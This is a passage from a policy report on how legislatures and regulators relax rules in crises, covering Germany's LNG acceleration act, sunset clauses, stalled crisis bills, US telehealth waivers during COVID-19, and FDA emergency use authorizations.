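The draft had also exempted terminals on land from the assessment. In committee, the governing parties restored it for them, partly to win over neighbors and partly because, as the Greens argued, a permit without an assessment would be easier to attack in court, and a lawsuit typically adds a year. The conservative opposition objected that this removed the bill's only substantial acceleration, and that the government could not say how much time the law would save compared with the normal procedure. The second complaint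 was fair, and nobody on the committee seems to have answered it with a figure.

The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened on December 17, 2022, Clean Energy Wire's *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation* reported. That was 199 days after the act took effect and just under ten months after Scholz's speech, a speed he called the new German pace.

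It is uncertain how much of this the act achieved. IRS Aktuell's *Konflikte um LNG Infrastruktur* (2025), an assessment by two planning researchers, reports that construction had begun by May 5, before the bill reached the Bundestag. The energy company Uniper had dropped an earlier plan for the site because it would be unprofitable, but the war abruptly changed that. The terminal itself was a chartered ship, which needed a jetty and a pipeline but no factory hall. The project still generated more than 3,500 pages of application documents, according to *First German LNG terminal to open in Wilhelmshaven*, published by the pipeline operator OGE. The act may have helped as much by protecting the project from court delays as by shortening the permitting process.

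The island of Rügen shows how much the result depended on agreement that there was an emergency. The loosened rules were largely the same as at Wilhelmshaven, but fear of a shortage was fading when the energy company RWE announced a large terminal off the island's coast in February 2023. About 2,500 people demonstrated at one seaside resort, and the town of Binz went to court. The government moved a smaller version into the port of Mukran, and the Bundestag added that site to the act in July 2023. The terminal received its operating permit only in April 2024, after a second winter without Russian pipeline gas, and by mid-2025 it was using less than a tenth of its permitted capacity.

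Critics disputed both the law's premise and its effects. In *Stellungnahme*, a submission to the Bundestag, the lawyer Ziehm argued that in spring 2022 the government lacked even halfway reliable data on gas supply and had overlooked or underestimated savings in other EU countries. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe points out in its *Faktencheck der deutschen LNG-Politik* (2026) that five sites got floating terminals without an impact assessment, and that the terminals supplied only 7% of German gas in 2023 and about 10% in 2025. The group also sued over the chlorine that the Wilhelmshaven ship discharges near a protected tidal flat, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled in December 2024 that the discharge was lawful. The low use is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because a government preparing for a possible shortage should expect not to need all the capacity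 it adds. It does count against the later sites, which Germany approved after the danger had eased.

### Sunset clauses and the quality of emergency laws

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognized risk, because they will know more when they have to decide again. Sunset clauses also win votes, because a doubtful member can treat the law as an experiment.

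Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Most of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance amendments were due to expire on December 31, 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. It kept renewing the other two, with one brief gap, until they lapsed in March 2020. The UK Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required a Commons vote every six months. Members of Parliament renewed it each time, though ministers retired some powers early. Most of the remaining powers expired on schedule in March 2022. The outcomes may have differed because police and intelligence agencies had a lasting use for their new powers, while few people wanted to keep pandemic rules outside a pandemic.

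Germany's exemptions lapsed on June 30, 2025. Lexmea's *LNG-Beschleunigungsgesetz*, a current edition of the act, lists the sections on impact assessment, nature protection and water as deleted, but the limits on lawsuits remain. The terminals also remain, with permits that can run to 2043. A sunset clause of this kind stops new projects from using the exemptions but doesn't affect projects already approved under them.

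Legislators also carried some tools from the energy emergency over into permanent law, according to *Beschleunigungsgesetze und -instrumente für umweltrelevante Planungs- und Zulassungsverfahren* (Grünberger, 2025), a review of German and EU laws for faster planning. Germany passed eight federal laws with "acceleration" in the title between 1985 and 2021. In little more than three years, the government that took office in late 2021 counted about 54 laws meant to speed things up. Grünberger expects real time savings in many areas but says the quality of decisions may fall. Other works argue against copying the gas law at all, including the legal article *LNG-Beschleunigungsgesetz als Blaupause* (2023), which examines the law's fit with constitutional, European and international law.

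Laws passed quickly in a crisis have had problems, but the evidence that speed caused them is anecdotal. British prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges that police had brought under the Coronavirus Act and found all of them wrong, mostly because officers had confused it with the separate lockdown regulations. The German act, even after an amendment in 2023, set a transitional deadline of June 31, 2025, a date that does not exist. Leahy told the Senate, while urging it to pass the PATRIOT Act, that parts of it would face difficult tests in court. Laws that took years also contain mistakes, so showing that speed causes them would require comparing emergency laws with ordinary ones of similar length and difficulty.

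### Crises that produced no law

The table includes only laws that passed, so it doesn't show how often a crisis leads to a law. Leaving out failed attempts also makes legislatures look faster than they are. The bank rescue would have been left out too if the House had not reversed its initial rejection. A fair estimate would start from a list of crises and include those that have not yet led to a law.

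A list of major laws passed quickly in a crisis leaves out the bills that stalled or failed. In May 2020, two months after the CARES Act, the House passed another relief bill of about $3 trillion. The Senate never voted on it, and the next large package became law only in late December, although the pandemic had grown worse. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate because it won 54 votes and needed 60.

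The closest counterpart to the German case is Senator Joe Manchin's proposal, made in 2022 during the same energy crisis, to speed up federal permits for pipelines, power lines and other energy projects. He withdrew the plan from a spending bill in September for lack of support, and in December it got 47 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress passed parts of it in June 2023 as part of a deal to avoid a default on the national debt.

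## Telehealth and professional licensing during COVID-19

In March 2020 American officials loosened four sets of rules that kept doctors from treating patients by video or phone: those on Medicare payment, privacy, state licensing, and controlled drugs. Loosening the Medicare rules required a new act of Congress, but officials could loosen the other three under existing powers. The Medicare rules are still loose in December 2026, but the privacy rules returned in 2023 and most states have ended their license waivers. A permanent rule on controlled drugs takes effect on January 1, 2027.

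### The rules before 2020

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, paid for telehealth only in narrow circumstances. The patient generally had to be in a designated rural area and had to leave home for a clinic, hospital or similar facility, according to the *Medicare Telemedicine Health Care Provider Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program. Most visits required live video, and some professionals, including physical therapists and audiologists, could not provide them, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A doctor could legally call a city patient at home but could not bill Medicare for a telehealth visit.

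Privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, limited which video software medical practices could use. The software company had to sign a contract accepting legal duties for patient data, which excluded many consumer apps.

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 set a further requirement for controlled drugs. A doctor must evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing them online, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rule *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). The act is named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. A doctor who had never examined him prescribed it, and he got it from an online pharmacy. Congress allowed seven exceptions, including a special registration for telemedicine, which DEA had still not created when the pandemic began.

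A doctor generally needed a license in the state where the patient was. A psychiatrist in Boston could lose the right to treat a college student who went home to another state for the summer.

### How the rules opened

The table counts the days from the health secretary's emergency declaration of January 31, 2020, to the legal act that loosened each rule.

| Rule | Loosened | Legal route | Days |
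|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's limits on place | March 17, for visits from March 6 | New statute, then a waiver | 46 |
| Privacy rules on software | March 17 | Enforcement discretion | 46 |
| In-person visit for controlled drugs | March 25 and 31 | Exception for emergencies in the 2008 act | 54 and 60 |
| License in the patient's state | Mostly from March, state by state | Governors' orders, medical board rules and some statutes | Varied |

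The Medicare waiver relied on section 1135 of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary suspend certain program rules once both the secretary and the president have declared emergencies. Congress extended that power to telehealth in a spending law signed on March 6. The president declared an emergency on March 13, and CMS announced the waiver four days later, making it retroactive to March 6.

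Congress had required telehealth patients to have an existing relationship with the doctor, but the health department promised not to audit claims to check for one, so the requirement had little practical force. On March 30, Medicare agreed to pay for more than 80 additional telehealth services, including emergency department visits (CGS Medicare, 2020).

The U.S. health department said it would not penalize providers under privacy rules for treating patients in good faith over everyday apps such as FaceTime or Skype. The waiver covered visits for any condition, not only COVID-19.

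The prescribing waiver took the longest of the three federal changes, although Congress had written the emergency exception 12 years earlier. DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) recounts that the agency put the exception into effect with two letters to registered clinicians. An exception already in law can evidently go unused for weeks, because someone still has to notice it and tell people how to use it.

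State license waivers varied widely. Alabama offered out-of-state doctors a free emergency license and expected to issue it within 48 hours, while a permanent license typically took two to three months. The emergency license did not allow them to prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine. Arkansas admitted only doctors from its six neighboring states, and only for telemedicine with existing patients. These details come from a tally by the Federation of State Medical Boards, *U.S. States and Territories Modifying Requirements for Telehealth in Response to COVID-19* (2023). Medicare also dropped its own requirement for a license in the patient's state, but this affected only payment, and doctors still had to follow state law.

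All four changes concerned where clinicians could practice, how they could do it and what they were paid. None let anyone without a license practice medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about AI prescribing pilots such as Utah's, which test the rule that practicing medicine requires a license. Tests, drugs and vaccines went through a separate process, emergency use authorization.

### How much use changed

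Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to CMS's *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021). Telehealth expanded within weeks of the rule changes, whereas wartime shipyards took years to reach full output after Congress freed the Navy from competitive bidding. Doctors and patients already owned phones and computers, and the privacy waiver let them use software they knew.

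Medicare's old limits on where patients could use telehealth had been holding it back. *Medicare telehealth visits exceeded 52 million in 2020* (Shryock, 2021) reported that 92% of patients who used telehealth that year did so from home, which Medicare had not previously allowed. But fear of infection also pushed patients toward video. Total visits to clinicians fell by about 11% in 2020, so telehealth made up for only part of the missed in-person care.

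Telehealth use later fell by more than half while Medicare's main waivers stayed in place, which helps separate the two causes. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) gives the percentage of people who had at least one telehealth visit, among those who received a service that Medicare would cover by telehealth.

| Year | Telehealth users | Share of eligible patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.8 million | 48% |
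| 2021 | 10.2 million | 34% |
| 2022 | 8.5 million | 29% |
| 2023 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 25% |
| 2025 | 6.4 million | 23% |

Roughly half of the 2020 level therefore seems to have come from the emergency itself. The rest has lasted and remains far above the pre-2020 level. Kyles (2026) suggests in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* that the small drop in 2025 may reflect the government shutdown that autumn.

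Telehealth use also varied by specialty and location. In 2020 it accounted for a third of visits to behavioral health specialists, 8% of visits to primary care providers, and 3% of visits to other specialists. People in cities used it more than people in rural areas, although the old rule had mostly reserved it for rural patients.

Telehealth services to Medicare patients from clinicians in other states grew about tenfold, from 17,286 in the first quarter of 2020 to 171,754 in the second, according to a *Health Affairs* study summarized in AIS Health's *How Will Interstate Telehealth Licensure Waivers' Expiration Impact Medicare Beneficiaries?* (2022). These services were still a small percentage of all outpatient visits.

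### Quality and cost

Patients who choose telehealth differ from those who don't, which makes its effects hard to measure. A survey of 14,950 people with Medicare, reported by HealthDay, found that telehealth users were more likely to be in fair or poor health or to have physical or cognitive limitations, and that they saw doctors more often. A simple comparison could therefore make telehealth look costly or harmful only because its users were sicker.

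CMS acknowledged in 2021, after the first year of heavy use, that the effect on quality of care needed more research.

In *Medicare telehealth coverage renewed for two years* (Henry, 2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) cites a finding that patients have 64% higher odds of completing a telehealth appointment than an in-person one. It also credits a virtual program for chronic conditions with saving $1,300 in a year for members with diabetes. These industry figures deserve caution because the AMA was lobbying for the waivers at the time, and a completed appointment isn't necessarily a useful one.

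### Six extensions for Medicare

Medicare's waivers would have ended with the public health emergency in May 2023, but Congress kept extending them, usually in laws that funded the government.

| Law signed | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ends |
| December 29, 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 21, 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
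| November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

Attaching the waivers to spending bills made them easy to renew but exposed them to unrelated disputes. When Congress failed to fund the government on October 1, 2025, the waivers lapsed for 43 days. Telemedicine visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days, according to an analysis of electronic medical records that DEA cites. In several states, including Florida and New York, they fell by nearly 40% or more.

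Most visits evidently continued, although doctors had no assurance of payment. Many probably expected Congress to restore the waivers and pay for visits made during the lapse, as it did in November. The waivers lapsed again after January 30, 2026, and the February law covered those few days retroactively too, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. Because Congress has now covered two lapses retroactively, a formal expiry date deters doctors less than it appears to.

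Some of the looser rules are now permanent. In December 2020, Congress passed a law letting Medicare patients anywhere in the country receive mental health care at home by telehealth. CMS has since dropped its limits on how often doctors can see hospital and nursing home patients by telehealth, and it lets many supervisors oversee staff by live video.

Medicare's old telehealth rules are due to return for most other care on January 1, 2028, according to Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026). New mental health patients will also generally need an in-person visit from then on. Congress also ordered new billing codes in the 2026 law for clinicians who have payment arrangements with telehealth platforms. The law firm Baker Donelson expects these codes to make audits easier (*Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*). Congress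 similarly combined looser rules with more oversight in the Second World War, when it first let the military skip competitive bidding and then, from 1942, had officials examine contractors' profits.

The privacy waiver, by contrast, ended with the emergency. The rules themselves had never changed, and the health department's Office for Civil Rights gave providers 90 more days, until August 9, 2023, to find software that complied with them.

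### The new rule on controlled drugs

On March 1, 2023, DEA proposed replacing its waiver with rules that would have kept some of the freedom to prescribe remotely. It received 38,369 comments, many of them asking for changes. With no final rule ready, DEA and the health department extended the full waiver on May 10, the day before the emergency ended. They extended it again in October 2023, November 2024 and December 2025. The last extension took effect one day after publication, without prior public comment.

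By then a return to the old rule, which DEA called a "telemedicine cliff," would have affected many patients. The agency cites unpublished data from 258 health care organizations showing that clinicians issued more than 7 million controlled-drug prescriptions in 2024 without a prior in-person evaluation, about 16% of the total. Patients' reliance on the waiver, which DEA had created for an emergency, had become a reason to keep it.

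On December 2, 2026, the DEA announced the special registration for telemedicine prescribing that Congress had first authorized 18 years earlier (DEA, 2026). The Telemedicine Prescribing Registration will cover Schedules III to V, the less tightly controlled drugs. The Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration will also cover Schedule II and is for specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice physicians. Doctors will also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients by telemedicine, unless an exemption applies, and must check state databases of patients' past prescriptions. Patients can still get some drugs for opioid addiction after a phone call.

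The DEA gave up two of its stricter ideas. It dropped a plan to register telehealth platforms, at least for now. It also replaced a nationwide database check with one covering selected states because a nationwide check was not feasible.

The current waiver runs through December 31, 2026. The new rule then takes effect, but a temporary authority to prescribe by video continues until August 15, 2027. Doctors who apply by that date can qualify to keep prescribing while they wait for a decision. Some record-keeping duties start in 2028, and doctors' reporting duties start in 2032.

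The DEA's final telehealth prescribing rule is looser than the rule before 2020 and tighter than the pandemic waiver. Kuntz (2026) notes in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* that stimulants remain available by video, but psychiatrists face new paperwork. Vaidya (2026) reports in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* that telehealth lobbyists think some provisions could reduce access.

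### The return of state licenses

Every state and the District of Columbia waived some part of its licensing rules during the emergency, according to *State Expansion of Telehealth and Licensing Waivers* (2022) by the Alliance for Connected Care, which campaigns for telehealth. The medical boards' tally from late December 2020 listed 41 states with waivers, two more that had closed theirs to new applicants, and seven with none.

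The number of waivers then fell steadily. The Alliance for Connected Care counted 24 states with license flexibilities in March 2022 and nine that December (*State Emergency Declarations Telehealth and Licensure Flexibilities During and Post COVID 19*, 2022). By May 24, 2023, FSMB found only two states with active waivers and one more whose waiver was closed to new applicants. The decline is clear, although the counts don't form a single series because the two organizations define a waiver somewhat differently.

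Some states kept narrower permissions for out-of-state doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards counted 21 states with a long-term or permanent way for these doctors to practice telemedicine. Arizona, for example, passed a law in 2021 that lets them register instead of getting a full license. Alabama, however, abolished a special license for telemedicine across state lines in 2022, which it had offered before the pandemic. It left an exception for doctors who treat patients there on fewer than 10 days a year or see fewer than 10 patients.

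Interstate compacts partly replaced the emergency waivers. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which opened in 2017, a doctor with a license in good standing in one member state can get licenses in others through a faster process. This avoids much of the paperwork and waiting, but the doctor still needs a license from each state, a requirement the waivers had often removed.

The compact had 42 member states by mid-2025 and had produced more than 170,000 licenses, according to IMLCC's *FY2025 Annual Report*. North Carolina began issuing licenses through it in January 2026 and took less than 10 days on average, the state's medical board reports in *IMLC's impact on NC* (2026). That is fast enough for a doctor who plans to work in a state regularly, but less helpful for one whose patient is there for a month. Other compacts cover professions such as counselors, dietitians and emergency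 medical staff.

Patients lost care when the waivers ended. They tended to stop seeing their out-of-state doctors rather than switch to in-person visits, according to a *JAMA Network Open* study described in mHealthIntelligence's *Visit Volumes Decline When Out-of-State Telehealth Waivers Expire*.

Attempts to relax licensing rules again through the courts have not succeeded so far. On August 31, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that New Jersey could require out-of-state specialists to get its license before treating residents by telemedicine (News From The States, *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth*, 2026). In September, a telehealth lobby and Johns Hopkins started a coalition to seek federal legislation on care across state lines (Pennic, *ATA Action Launches Cross-State Care Coalition*, 2026).

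### Why payment rules stayed loose and license rules returned

Both kinds of waiver would have expired without renewal, so their survival depended largely on how hard they were to renew. Congress could extend Medicare's waivers nationwide by adding a few paragraphs to a bill it had to pass anyway. License waivers needed a decision in every state, and most depended on a governor's emergency declaration, so a governor who ended the emergency for other reasons would usually end the license waiver too. However, Indiana, New Hampshire and Vermont kept some flexibility after their emergencies ended, while Connecticut and Delaware dropped theirs during the emergency.

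The medical profession also took different positions on the payment and licensing rules. The AMA lobbied to make Medicare's payment waivers permanent, but it supports licensing doctors in the state where the patient receives care (Robeznieks, 2023, *How state licensing has evolved to meet telehealth's challenges*). Self-interest can explain only part of this difference. Payment waivers bring doctors income and license waivers bring them competitors, but the AMA also backed the compact, which makes it easier for competitors to enter. State boards also have a safety argument, since a license gives them a direct way to discipline a doctor who harms a patient in their state.

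The number of people affected probably mattered too. Millions of Medicare patients had used telehealth at home by 2023, and many would have noticed if it stopped. Patients with a doctor in another state were fewer and scattered across the country.

But popularity alone does not keep a rule relaxed. The privacy waiver covered telehealth providers nationwide and still ended on schedule, most likely because compliant software was available by then. Doctors can also satisfy a license rule by getting the license, which the compact has made easier. But a 75-year-old in Chicago cannot satisfy Medicare's old requirement to be in a rural area, so Congress must either keep waiving it or end coverage of those visits.

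## Emergency use authorization of tests, drugs and vaccines

The FDA normally has to approve or clear a drug, vaccine or test kit before a company can sell it. In an emergency, the agency can instead issue an emergency use authorization, a temporary permission that requires less evidence. In 2020 it authorized one COVID-19 test the day after it received the complete application, and the first COVID-19 vaccine after three weeks. The emergency also made it harder for hospital laboratories to use tests they had designed themselves, which worsened the country's shortage of tests in February 2020.

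### How the power works

Congress created emergency use authorization because it feared bioterrorism. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion for vaccines and other countermeasures, including some that were not fully tested. The act also let the FDA authorize such products without its usual approval, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). A 2003 defense act had introduced a narrower version of this power for military emergencies.

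Under *21 U.S.C. § 360bbb-3 Authorization For Medical Products For Use In Emergencies*, emergency authorization requires two prior decisions. First, the health, defense or homeland security secretary determines that there is a threat of a kind the statute lists. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a class of products. The statute covers an "actual or potential emergency," so officials do not have to wait for the threat to arrive. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists the four declarations the health secretary issued for COVID-19 between February 4 and March 27, 2020. They were legally separate from the public health emergency of January 31, so they could outlast it.

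Each product must then meet four criteria. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and no adequate, approved alternative can be available. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. By contrast, full approval of a drug requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, normally from well-controlled trials. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) compare the two standards.

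The lower standard is only a minimum, and the FDA can ask for much more. In 2020 it accepted a few small studies for a malaria drug but expected trials with tens of thousands of people for vaccines. The agency must publish its reasons for each authorization and revocation, as FDA (2020) notes in the Federal Register. Makers of authorized products get immunity from most injury lawsuits.

### The first COVID-19 test, step by step

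The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually develops the first American test for a new disease. It began discussing one with the FDA on January 9, 2020. Developers can send the FDA early data for comment before they formally apply. The CDC needed a patient sample to show that its test worked and could not get one until it identified the first US case, which it confirmed on January 20.

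The CDC completed its application on February 3, and the FDA authorized the test the next day, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Under the letter of authorization, only laboratories that the CDC had designated could run the test, doctors had to receive fact sheets on reading the results, and any change to the test needed the FDA's agreement.

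The CDC sent test kits to 115 laboratories. By February 10, ten public health laboratories had reported that one of the test's components did not work properly, and two days later 26 had. An FDA official later traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing. On February 26 the FDA let laboratories leave out the faulty component. It also let outside contractors make the test, and they released more than a million tests in the first week of March and more than ten million in the third. Emergency authorization had taken one day, but many laboratories then went weeks without a usable test.

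### Laboratory tests under a new requirement

Hospital and university laboratories often design tests for their own use. The FDA has long maintained that it can regulate these tests, but it normally used enforcement discretion and left the laboratories to a separate federal quality program. Once the February 4 declaration took effect, the agency required an authorization for every COVID-19 test, including those designed by laboratories. *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021) explains that the authorization gave companies selling test kits a faster alternative to full review but added a requirement for laboratories.

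The need for FDA approval mattered once the CDC's test failed. *Deadly Delay* (Evans and Clayton, 2020) reports that a research laboratory in Seattle had prepared in late January to test swabs from a flu study, but on February 16 it received an order to stop because it had no FDA approval. AACC, an association of clinical chemists, asked the FDA to use enforcement discretion again. The Association of Public Health Laboratories made a similar request on February 24, which the FDA at first declined.

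On February 29 the FDA began letting laboratories certified for complex testing use a test once they had validated it and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to apply for an authorization. Seven laboratories had notified the agency within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. Brennan (2020) reported in *FDA Opens Path for States to Regulate COVID-19 Tests* that on March 16 the FDA also let states take responsibility for tests from laboratories within their borders.

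The recognition lag was 11 days, from the first failure reports on February 10 to February 21, when the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the CDC's test. The FDA had assumed that dozens were, and first learned otherwise from the press. The decision lag was another eight days.

Starting March 16, commercial manufacturers could also sell tests before authorization, but few did. One manufacturer told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers would not pay for its test without an authorization, and protection from lawsuits also depended on authorization.

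The health department went further on August 19, 2020, when it announced that the FDA could not require review of laboratory-designed tests without first making a rule through notice and comment. Medtech Insight's *FDA Stops Granting EUAs For Lab Developed Tests* reported that the FDA then stopped authorizing these tests, which denied their makers the legal protection that came with authorization. The department reversed its position in November 2021. The FDA issued a rule in 2024, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

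### Antibody tests

Antibody tests show whether someone was infected in the past but cannot diagnose a current infection. The FDA expected them to be useful mainly for research and wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. On March 16, 2020, it therefore let developers sell antibody tests without any authorization, as long as they validated the tests, notified the agency and included certain information with the tests.

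By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed poorly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. On May 4, 49 days into the policy, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. By then, it had finished reviewing only 12 antibody tests.

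The federal government also began testing the products at the National Cancer Institute. Two-thirds of the applications for antibody tests that the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By November the FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market, and its officials later wrote that the March policy "was flawed." The agency could tighten the policy this quickly because it had loosened its requirements through guidance, which it can revise without a rulemaking.

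### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 President Trump began promoting hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, as a treatment for COVID-19. On March 28, one day after the declaration for drugs took effect, the FDA authorized it and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was laboratory experiments and a few small patient studies.

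Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because the FDA had approved it for other diseases. The authorization mainly let the government send donated tablets from its emergency stockpile to hospitals, though it also looked like an official endorsement. Rick Bright, who had led the federal agency that requested the authorization, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that the decision resulted from political pressure.

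On April 24, the FDA warned that hydroxychloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. Results released on June 5 from RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it. In less than three months, the trial had produced the kind of evidence that full approval would have required.

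### Vaccines

The FDA held vaccines to a stricter standard under the same statute. It reasoned that millions of healthy people would take them, so an unsafe vaccine could do far more harm than an ineffective drug given to the very sick. In June 2020 it set a goal of at least 50% effectiveness. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, since most serious vaccine side effects appear within that time.

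The two-month requirement made authorization before the November 3 election practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance, and when the FDA published it on October 6, Trump called it a "political hit job." The manufacturers, however, wanted a strict standard. Nine of them had promised in September not to seek approval without results from large trials, probably because many people would have refused a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed.

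| Vaccine | Application | Authorization | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | November 20, 2020 | December 11, 2020 | 21 |
| Moderna | November 30, 2020 | December 18, 2020 | 18 |
| Johnson & Johnson | February 4, 2021 | February 27, 2021 | 23 |

Casciotti (2022) considers these three authorizations by far the most significant test of the emergency power up to that point.

The follow-up requirement probably caused little delay. On November 9, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, and it applied for authorization 11 days later, when it had the two months of safety data. Pfizer may also have lost time by dropping an earlier analysis of its results after talks with the FDA. That analysis might have produced an answer in October, although from fewer infections.

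### Money, parallel work and looser rules

The Pfizer vaccine received emergency authorization 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest developed, took about four years. Most of the time saved did not come from the emergency authorization.

The US government committed about $18 billion to its vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and paid several companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government ordered its first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Without such guarantees, companies normally wait for good trial results before building production lines, to avoid wasting money on a failed product.

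Companies also overlapped trial stages usually run one after another. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March, before some of the usual animal studies had finished, and began its largest trial in July while its mid-stage trial was still running. The FDA had to agree to these plans, but could do so under its ordinary trial rules. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and mRNA also helped, as did the severity of the epidemic, because a vaccine trial ends sooner when more participants catch the disease.

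The Pfizer vaccine received full approval on August 23, 2021, more than eight months after its emergency authorization. Full approval rested on about six months of follow-up instead of two, and the review took 97 days instead of 21. Together, these differences suggest that the looser emergency rules saved roughly six and a half months. That is a small part of the total time saved, but it included the worst winter of the pandemic, and about 170 million Americans were fully vaccinated by the time of full approval.

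The implementation lag was about four months if measured to the date when half of American adults had received a first dose. Supply was the main limit at first.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for participants to catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus, so they can learn whether the vaccine works from perhaps a hundred people in a few weeks. Researchers had already used such trials for influenza, malaria and cholera.

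Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020. They argued that a faster vaccine could save thousands of lives, and that young, healthy volunteers faced a low risk of death, might catch the virus anyway, and could consent to the danger as living kidney donors do. In April, 35 members of the House of Representatives urged regulators to consider the idea, and tens of thousands of people signed up as potential volunteers through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

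Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became badly ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. That weakened the comparison with kidney donors, whose risks surgeons know well. A trial in people in their twenties would also provide little evidence about protection for the elderly, and regulators would still want safety data from thousands of people. Researchers would first have to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose, which would use up much of the time saved.

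No US law banned trials that deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus, but one would have needed the FDA's permission and an ethics board's approval. Federal scientists began preparing a strain in case they needed it, but no such trial took place in the US during the emergency. British ethics reviewers approved a trial in February 2021, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March. Of the 34 unvaccinated young adults in the final analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill.

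The British study supports the claim that the risk to young volunteers was low. It began three months after the first American vaccine authorizations, so the US refusal probably did not delay those vaccines much. The refusal could have caused a longer delay if infections had been rare in 2020, because the ordinary trials would have taken longer.

### Too slow or too lax

Evans and Clayton make the harshest case that the FDA was too slow, calling its treatment of laboratory-designed tests "possibly the deadliest regulatory overreach in U.S. history." They argue that Congress never gave the agency clear power over these tests and that the existing quality program already required laboratories to validate them. Even after it loosened the rule, the agency told a Seattle testing partnership backed by the Gates Foundation in May 2020 to stop returning results to patients until the partnership had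 authorization.

The later reviews *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* and *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022* disagree about the law, but both conclude that the requirement slowed some early laboratory tests. Most developers also had little access to virus samples until mid or late March, and 77% of those who answered the inspector general's question on the subject had trouble getting material to validate their tests. Dropping the requirement on February 4 would therefore have helped only the few laboratories that were ready, but even a few would have made a difference then.

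The evidence that the FDA was too lax is just as concrete. It found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications it examined for laboratory-designed diagnostic tests. Patients had been getting results from some of these tests for weeks or months, though nobody knows how many of the results were wrong. Of the first seven laboratories to use the February 29 policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had tests with design or validation problems. In August 2020 the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefits of blood plasma from recovered patients when he announced its authorization, and apologized the next day.

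Workload contributed to both problems. The FDA authorized 320 COVID-19 tests in the first year of the pandemic, compared with 17 tests in a year during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It reviewed every application until May, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revisions. Among developers who answered the inspector general's survey, 91% of those with experience of both emergency and ordinary FDA review got their first COVID-19 test authorized, compared with 40% of those with neither. The agency might have done better to let experienced laboratories start sooner and to check unfamiliar manufacturers first. In March it did nearly the opposite, allowing antibody tests from almost anyone.

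### What remains of the authorizations

The authorizations remained in effect after the public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023. Eight weeks earlier, in HHS's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023), the health secretary had amended the legal finding behind them to also cover a "significant potential" for an emergency. On June 29, 2026, the department announced that it would end all four declarations after a notice period.

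| Products | Declaration took effect | Authorizations end | Time in force |
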